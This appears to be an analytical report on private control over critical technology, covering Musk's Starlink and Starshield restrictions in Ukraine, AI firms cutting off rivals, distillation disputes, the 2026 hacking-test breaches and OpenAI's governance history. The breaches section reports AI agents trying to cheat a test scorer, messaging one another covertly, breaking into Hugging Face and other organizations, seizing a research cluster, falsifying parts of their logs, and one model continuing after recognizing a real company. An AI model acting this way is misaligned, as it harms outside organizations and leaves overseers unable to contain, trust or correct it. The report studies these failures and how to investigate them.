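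Those were a tiny share of Ukraine's terminals, but they were at the front. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. The shutdown may have delayed Ukraine's victory there, but Ukraine still retook the town and the city of Kherson.

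Musk has given no reason for the order, and in March 2025 he wrote that "we would never do such a thing". The three people believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior American officials shared. Just before the order, he asked officials in Washington whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink in battle.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but named no error and did not answer a long list of questions. The outage is hard to doubt, because people who were in the area described it to Reuters, although one remembered it lasting several hours and another several days. Musk probably gave the order, since three sources had knowledge of it and SpaceX's denial was so vague, but no document has come out to prove it. It is less certain that the outage caused the encirclement at Beryslav to fail. Encirclements fail for many reasons, and the two men who blamed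 Starlink were on the side attempting it, so they may have had a motive to blame something other than their own forces.

In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks. She said SpaceX had never meant the service for "offensive purposes". The steps were apparently not very thorough, because Ukrainian sea drones and bombers later carried Starlink antennas.

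### Restrictions on Russia and Ukraine in 2026

Musk has also used this power against Russia. Starlink is not licensed there, but Russian troops had obtained terminals through middlemen and were mounting them on attack drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, started talks with Musk about stopping this, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked terminals in Ukraine that the Ukrainian government had not registered. Musk called the Russian use unauthorized and said the measures seemed to have worked. This is the best documented of his decisions, because Russian military bloggers complained that units had lost their communications.

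SpaceX also made commercial terminals stop working above a certain speed, which hindered Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, puts the limit at 70 to 90 kilometers per hour (Censor.NET, *Ukraine is physically unable to use commercial Starlink for strikes*). Ukraine's faster drones therefore depend on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that uses the same satellites and that SpaceX supplies under American government contracts.

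Over the summer Zelensky asked for permission to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia. Musk refused, calling it an escalation. Zelensky says he had already persuaded President Trump, believing that Musk agreed, and that Trump felt "kind of tricked" when Musk turned out to be against it. If so, Musk's refusal mattered even after Trump had been persuaded. But *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Trump made no commitment when Zelensky raised the matter at the White House in July. It also points out that Musk has a business reason for caution, because two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect Russia of developing a weapon that would scatter shrapnel among his satellites.

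On the night of October 13, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometers per hour. This hardly affected soldiers with stationary terminals, but many of Ukraine's strike drones fly at about twice that speed. At half speed, they spend twice as long within range of Russian air defenses. Slowed interceptor drones had little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered drones, and Zelensky said some Russian attacks got through as a result. Full speed returned on October 24, but Ukrainian units reported the limit again from November 10. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that by the end of November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory. These reports come from the Ukrainian side, but they are detailed and come from many units. The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are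 Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) reports that SpaceX denied the limit had come back, saying "There has been no change".

Nobody has admitted ordering the limit. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no such order. Trump said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries (published in The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed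 the decision to Musk. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, also attributed it to him and added that Trump asked him to restore the service.

Both reports could be partly right, since someone in the White House may have wanted the service slowed and Musk may have obliged. Two remarks suggest that he was involved. Trump said in October that the main thing was that Musk had "put everything back the way it was". According to Yeni Şafak's *Musk defends Starlink curbs, says offensive drone use never permitted*, Musk wrote on October 24 that SpaceX had "last week" closed a loophole that let Ukraine use Starlink for offensive drone strikes. He was referring to the commercial service, but Beskrestnov says that service's speed limit had already made such strikes impossible. Musk more likely than not agreed to the October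 limit, but it is unclear whether the limit was his idea.

### Declining to help or deciding a battle

Musk presents himself as an owner who declines to take part in attacks. He told the DealBook audience that he doesn't want to make decisions that could get people killed, and that the US government should be responsible for military uses of his technology. Nobody is obliged to supply every attack a customer plans, and in 2022 people who knew much more than he did about the risk of nuclear war were worried about it. His account fits his refusals over Crimea and Russia fairly well.

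It doesn't fit the reported shutdown near Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were in their own country and already relied on the service. One of the three people who described the order said it let Musk take "the outcome of a war into his own hands". Senator Jack Reed, who then chaired the Armed Services Committee, had made the same objection after the Crimea story. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on American national security.

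A supplier's refusal does less harm if the customer knows about it in advance. An army that knows where coverage ends can use radio relays or choose another target. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two limits in advance, but the Ukrainians learned where Starlink's coverage ended when their drones stopped responding. The troops near Kherson couldn't tell whether they faced a technical fault, Russian sabotage or something else. So even if Musk's version of the Crimea story is right, he gave Ukraine too little warning.

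Musk also can't stay neutral simply by keeping out of attacks. He says that Ukraine's front would have collapsed without Starlink and that Russia would have won. Because Ukraine depends so much on Starlink, he affects the war whether he continues the service, limits it or stops it. He could reduce his part by publishing rules and leaving exceptions to a government, which is roughly what he says he wants, but in 2022, and perhaps again in 2026, he seems to have decided for himself.

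Ukraine would not necessarily be safer if Washington made every decision. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukrainian accounts in a government program for sharing satellite images, while it was pressing Zelensky to negotiate with Russia. Maxar, which supplied the images, told the Kyiv Independent that the government had made the decision (*Maxar Technologies restricts Ukraine's access to satellite imagery*).

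The case shows that Musk is willing to overrule a customer at war on his own judgment. It is weak evidence that he would use AI to attack anyone, because the known decisions all withheld a service, and most seem to have been meant to prevent escalation. The decisions also don't show that he objects to military technology in general, since xAI has agreed to develop AI for warfighting. He seems to object mainly to being personally responsible for attacks that use a product he considers civilian.

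### From satellites to AI models

How far a developer could do the same with an AI model depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Service | Can the owner cut it off? | What can the owner see? |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | Yes, at once, by area or by speed | Where terminals are and how fast they move |
| AI model in the developer's own data centers | Yes, at once, by customer | Usually the requests themselves |
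| Claude on the military's classified systems | No, but Anthropic can withhold later versions | Nothing that officers ask |
| Downloaded model, such as Llama | No | Nothing |

A satellite network only works if its operator constantly runs it, but a trained model is a file that others can run without the company that made it. OpenAI's models on classified networks are somewhere in between, because the company still filters and monitors their use.

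A developer that runs the model itself has one advantage over Musk if it can read users' requests. Starlink's location data doesn't reveal what a soldier is doing, which may be why Musk had to ask officials in Washington. The developer could refuse to help with one kind of attack while still helping with others. It could also make the answers slightly worse, which a user would find harder to notice than a terminal that stops working.

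Users come to depend on AI models much as Ukraine came to depend on Starlink. Officers build their routines and software around a particular model, so replacing it takes time. But the Pentagon had several other AI suppliers to choose from, while Ukraine had no such choice for satellite internet. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, about 12 times as many as its nearest competitor, OneWeb, and an industry analyst told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink.

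The United States is therefore less exposed to a developer's decisions than Ukraine was to Musk's. A smaller country whose army used an American model over the internet would be in much the same position as Ukraine, since either the company or the US government could cut it off. It could protect itself by running a model on its own computers, as France does with Mistral's, or by keeping a downloaded model in reserve, even a weaker one.

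## AI and commercial rivals: access bans, copying disputes and the 2026 breaches

AI companies depend on one another's products too, and several have cut off a competitor much as Musk can cut off an army. Attacking a competitor's computers would go much further. Neither press reports nor the lawsuits discussed below seem to show that the head of a frontier developer has ordered such an attack. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google did break into other organizations' systems in 2026, but nobody has shown that a person told them to.

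### Cutting off competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons ahead of a major launch. The ban on OpenAI was strict, since companies in most industries test their competitors' products, and Anthropic restricted Windsurf over a sale that hadn't happened. But a company may generally choose its customers, and neither action damaged anything OpenAI owned.

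OpenAI did much the same to Musk in 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another coding tool, on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the date. It said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. One of its examples was that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted this under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk called it an industry standard.

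The ban probably did Cursor little harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but he also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed, which suggests it wasn't trying to hurt Cursor as much as possible.

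Anthropic took the opposite course and promised Cursor more computing power for Claude, even though Cursor now belonged to the owner of xAI. Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which had agreed to supply it with computing capacity. AI companies therefore seem to decide whom to cut off based on business relations and personal feuds at least as much as on a general rule about competitors.

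### Disputes over copying

A company can copy a competitor's AI capabilities without damaging its systems by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got around this by using resellers, one of which ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

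| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies on political topics that would satisfy censors |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

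If this is right, senior people at Moonshot took part in a deliberate and deceptive campaign against a competitor. No one has shown as much about the breaches described below. But the campaign is poor evidence that Moonshot's leaders would want to damage Anthropic, because a company that copies Claude needs Claude to keep working well.

None of the three companies appears to have responded publicly to the figures. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records. The accusation also supports Anthropic's campaign for chip controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so isn't evidence that the controls have failed. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model, so it doesn't establish that dependence. The practice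 isn't unique to China, as Musk's testimony shows.

Most of Anthropic's defenses are ones any online business would use against fraud. It looks for suspicious patterns, checks new accounts more strictly and shares what it learns with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for legitimate customers. This is about as close as any developer has openly come to interfering with a rival's model, but it is still a defense because it affects only those who take the answers against Anthropic's terms. Planting errors to make a rival's model fail later would be much harder to justify, because the rival's customers would suffer too. Anthropic has not announced anything of that kind.

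### The breaches of 2026

In all four companies' cases, the model was taking a test of its hacking skills. Developers run these tests with some of the usual safeguards off to find out what the model can do. They rely on isolated computers to keep it away from real targets, but in these cases the isolation failed.

| Developer | When | Whose systems | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
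| Anthropic | From April | Three unnamed organizations | July 30 |
| Google | May | Three unnamed companies | September |
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, and an application on the cloud platform Modal | July 21, when OpenAI admitted its part |
| Meta | Date not public | One unnamed company | August 5 |

The breach involving OpenAI was by far the largest. From July 8, the company gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software in one prescribed way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its systems on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

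Two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

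The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the prescribed way, and agents stuck on such a task looked for a trick that would earn a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and thought an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, and stealing an answer key seems to have been less important. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check.

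Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three organizations. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the computers connected to the internet through a misunderstanding, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they were offline. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognizing that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

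Meta's case also came from an error in a test run with Irregular. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies and stopped by itself each time, a Google vice president said in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked.

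### Evidence about the leaders

The breaches show how poorly the developers contained and monitored their models, as well as how skilled the models were at hacking. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. After Meta's admission, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much is at stake and asking for federal testing standards.

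The evidence suggests that nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that no human directed its agents' actions. The company would say so in any case, but outside investigators also examined the agents' instructions and found test tasks and an explicit rule against solving them in any way but the intended one. In their private reasoning, many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and wrong. They would probably not have debated this if their instructions had named Hugging Face as the target.

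The choice of victim also looks accidental. Hugging Face hosts other developers' models and doesn't compete with OpenAI for the lead in AI, so OpenAI had little to gain from damaging it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, so it wasn't shielding OpenAI from the start. In the other companies' cases, at least two victims merely had the same name as a fictional company in a test. But most of the victims remain unnamed, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them competes with the developer whose model broke in.

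The people suing the companies don't allege that anyone ordered the breaches either, though they have reason to make the strongest accusation they can support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking law, deliberately disabling safeguards for the test and supervising its agents carelessly. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit is "completely without merit" (*OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). On November 12 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), adds later incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. It too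 describes models acting without human control. The two suits are not fully independent, because a lawyer from LASST also represents the four groups. The plaintiffs in both suits wrote their complaints before they could demand any internal documents.

Competitors have been just as quick to sue each other. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to obtain secrets about its chatbot and data centers, according to IANS's *Musk's xAI alleges theft of trade secrets in lawsuit against OpenAI*. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware designs, which OpenAI denies stealing, as Dagens' *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* reports. Both suits allege that employees took information to a new employer. Musk has sued OpenAI so often that he would surely have publicized an AI attack on xAI if he had known of one.

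The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has limits. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, none of them about what OpenAI's executives knew or decided. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model involved in the attack. The agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the records. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied for analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These limits would matter more if other evidence suggested that someone had ordered the attack, but none does.

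OpenAI's leaders are still responsible for running dangerous tests behind inadequate barriers. That is evidence of how much risk to others they will accept to keep developing quickly.

### Accidents as cover for an attack

A deliberate attack would be easier to pass off as an accident now than in 2025. If one developer's model had broken into another's systems then, most people would have suspected that the developer ordered it. Today the developer could say that a test had gone wrong, and several real accidents would make this believable. LASST argues that AI companies should not escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The argument is about accidents, but it matters more for an attack disguised as one, because juries usually need proof of intent to convict someone of a serious computer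 crime.

An executive might harm others without giving an order, by leaving a capable model poorly contained and hoping that it hurt somebody else. This would be a bad way to attack a particular competitor, because a model that escapes by accident goes wherever its task leads it. The OpenAI agents went to Hugging Face and Modal, then targeted OpenAI's own network, where they gained control of a research cluster.

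Someone who wanted to be sure a model damaged a rival would have to steer it, which leaves evidence. Developers store the instructions they give their models and often the models' written reasoning. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of that reasoning in all tests and training where its strongest models use software tools. An executive who wanted to hide an order would have to keep it out of these records or delete them, and deleting them would itself look suspicious. A claim that the damage was accidental might be believed once, but few people would believe it if a company's models damaged its main competitor twice, each time just before a product launch.

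The best safeguard is a prompt outside investigation that covers more than the agents' behavior. METR and Redwood had good access to what the agents wrote, but to tell an accident from a disguised attack, investigators would also need to ask who chose the test, who decided on the safeguards and whether anyone in management had taken an interest in the victim.

Noticing an attack at all may be the greater difficulty. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, some of which were months old. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion but could not identify the attacker. For weeks, OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing on its own systems, even though AI developers presumably watch their networks more closely than most businesses do.

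### What sabotage would gain and cost

Sabotage would mainly help a developer by delaying a competitor's model for a few months, so that it could sign up customers who would otherwise have waited for that model. But sabotage is an inefficient way to win customers, because the saboteur takes all the risk and shares the gain with every other competitor. If xAI secretly delayed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably win more of OpenAI's customers than xAI would. Competitors also face delays without being sabotaged. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run and moved staff to security work, at what it called significant cost.

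But an executive who ordered an attack on a rival would risk prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows up to ten years for intentionally damaging another company's computers, even for a first offense. The company could also lose customers. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the accidents had already eroded trust in frontier models, and he predicted that developers would lose business. Most customers seem to have stayed, but they would have a much better reason to leave a company that had deliberately attacked a competitor, since that company might also read or damage their data.

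An attack would also need engineers, at least for now, to prepare the model and keep quiet about it. Any of them could later tell a new employer, a prosecutor or a reporter, and the best engineers often move between the same few companies, as xAI's complaint about its former employees shows. AI weakens this deterrent, because fewer people know about an intrusion when a model can carry out most of it by itself.

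The victim could retaliate, too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have models that have broken into real systems, so any of them that attacked another would risk an attack in return. A victim could also retaliate legally, such as by cutting off supplies. Musk cut off OpenAI before OpenAI cut off Cursor. SpaceX could withdraw computing capacity from Anthropic, and Anthropic could withdraw Claude from Cursor, and each would lose something it uses every day.

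A rough calculation shows how these considerations compare. Suppose an executive owns $20 billion of his company, roughly what each of Anthropic's founders has. Suppose also that a successful act of sabotage would raise the company's value by 2%, and that exposure would cut it in half. (Both percentages are invented.) He gains $0.4 billion if nobody finds out and loses $10 billion if somebody does. If p is the chance of exposure, he breaks even when

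(1 − p) × 0.4 = p × 10

or at p ≈ 4%. He would have to be at least 96% sure of getting away with it, before even considering prison or his conscience. Few people could be that sure of a crime that involves several colleagues and a large computer system full of logs.

The result changes if the executive thinks the race is about to be decided. Company heads such as Altman and Amodei expect AI to speed up the research that produces the next AI, and the same expectation leads Hendrycks and colleagues to predict sabotage between states. If an executive believed that delaying one rival at the right moment would double his company's value, he would gain $20 billion from success, and the equation becomes

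(1 − p) × 20 = p × 10

so that he would come out ahead at any chance of exposure below 67%. The ordinary rewards of competition are therefore a weak motive for sabotage, while the belief that the winner will take everything is a strong one. An executive with that belief would also expect his rivals to share it, and might fear that they would strike first.

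## OpenAI's founders and the fear of an AI dictatorship

In 2015 OpenAI's founders came close to believing that the winner of the AI race would take everything, but they responded lawfully, by starting a competing laboratory. Their private emails, made public mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, show that they feared Demis Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship. By 2017 two of them feared the same of Musk and did not fully trust Sam Altman either.

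### The fear of DeepMind

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. His email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence.

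A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, the five would decide. Musk agreed to everything. Altman's email also called a future of distributed power the safest one, and he apparently saw no conflict between that and having five businessmen govern the project.

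Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy, and the released emails contain none. Google's resources were reason enough to worry about a monopoly, whatever Hassabis wanted. Hassabis later proposed an international research center, which would be the opposite of what Musk feared.

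The founders were sometimes franker with one another than with the public. OpenAI launched in December 2015 promising to spread AI widely. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, wrote to the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". When Wired asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman drafted a reply that said OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology but didn't mention recruitment.

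### The struggle over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever thought building it might take up to $10 billion in hardware. He, Brockman and Musk agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

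Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, that they could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he put in enough time. But they wanted an ironclad guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed. When Zilis passed this on, Musk called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

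The talks resumed, and Musk asked for 50 to 60% of the shares. In mid-September he proposed that he could appoint four directors to the board and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four directors would have 25% of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. If everyone else on that board opposed the founders, he added, "we should probably lose".

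Musk's rule for adding directors undermined this assurance. A new director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. With four of the seven directors, Musk could have kept his majority indefinitely by blocking new appointments. He may well have intended to give up control, but the terms he described would not have required it.

On September 20, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. They shared his worry that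 Hassabis could create a dictatorship, and so thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to.

They thought Musk might sincerely plan to share power and then change his mind as AGI came closer. They also rejected his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest protection, arguing that a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

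They were less worried about Altman. They credited him with standing his ground on control when they had been ready to ignore the question. But they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. His stated reasons had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Zilis's notes, he also said he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found their messages childish at times. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* observes that neither Musk nor Altman seems to have taken the criticism well. Musk then pressed for OpenAI to merge with Tesla, and left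 its board in February 2018 after the others refused.

### The promises that followed

After Musk left, OpenAI made two sets of promises that addressed the danger Sutskever had described. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is still on its website. The company promises to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the Charter, and Musk had replied "Sounds fine".

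Few companies promise in advance to give up a race and assist a rival, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, how close it is to building AGI and what counts as assistance. In 2018 the rival most likely to build AGI first was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders were unlikely to step aside for it, having just described its head as a potential dictator. OpenAI has shown no sign of stopping for Anthropic either, though Anthropic might seem to qualify, since former OpenAI staff founded it to put safety first and Amodei thinks powerful AI may be very near. OpenAI can answer that Anthropic isn't ahead.

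In March 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit company and put it under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the directors could own shares, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

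### The removal of Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Sutskever and Helen Toner. Toner had quarreled with Altman a few weeks before over her paper, which compared OpenAI's signals unfavorably with Anthropic's.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever himself signed it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that Altman returned within five days, after new directors had replaced most of those who dismissed him. A law firm that the new board hired later concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

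The directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive but not enough support to keep him out. They had barely explained their decision, and many employees owned shares that they were about to sell at a high price. The episode showed that Musk had been partly right in 2017. The ability to leave was the greatest power at OpenAI, and the employees used it to protect their chief executive from the board. But the episode doesn't prove that no board can remove an AI company's head, since the directors might have prevailed with a better-documented case and a successor whom the staff respected.

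The staff's power also limits a chief executive. Altman could not have returned without the staff, and he would have trouble doing anything most of them strongly opposed. This limit weakens as AI takes over their work.

### What remains after the restructuring

OpenAI later planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after a backlash, according to ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What?* (2025). But it still turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. ProMarket notes that management largely decides how to pursue that purpose and how to measure success.

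The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms of the October 2025 restructuring. In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's aims.

| Promise of 2018 or 2019 | What remains |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the business's directors, unless it chooses to give up the special shares that carry this right |
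| Investors' profits have a ceiling | Nothing; investors now hold ordinary shares |
| OpenAI will not help to concentrate power unduly | Still in the Charter; Altman also promises to "resist" the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" |
| OpenAI will assist a rival that is close to success | Still in the Charter, but absent from Altman's principles |

Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes him as rewriting the company's principles, but he doesn't claim to replace the Charter, and OpenAI agreed with California to keep publishing it. The agreement doesn't list Charter changes among those that need the nonprofit's approval or notice to the state, so OpenAI could probably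 drop the Charter's promise to assist a rival whenever it became inconvenient.

The nonprofit's control is more substantial. Its board's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and on safety and security the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board. But only one other nonprofit director had to be off that board within a year of the restructuring, so most of the nonprofit's directors could also sit on the board they oversee. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, so he has time to go to court, but he can't veto the change himself.

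These powers are better suited to stopping a dangerous product than a coup, because someone who wanted to seize power with an AI system would not need to release it. The committee also has a right to approve other actions that affect safety. That right may cover secret use inside the company, but the committee can exercise it only if its members find out.

### The lawsuit and the trial

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had abandoned the mission for profit. Private notes that Brockman kept in November 2017 became public before the trial. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's remarks that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and that converting it to a for-profit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They also quoted Brockman's worry that if he said he was committed to the nonprofit and then created a for-profit three months later, "it was a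 lie".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages. OpenAI says Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, and that he and Sutskever did not lie because they never accepted them. In one case the context clearly helps OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had quoted Musk as insisting that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavor, but the notes of the call show that he was asking how to turn it into some kind of corporation with a philanthropic purpose. OpenAI also printed embarrassing lines, such as Brockman's "the true answer is that we want him out".

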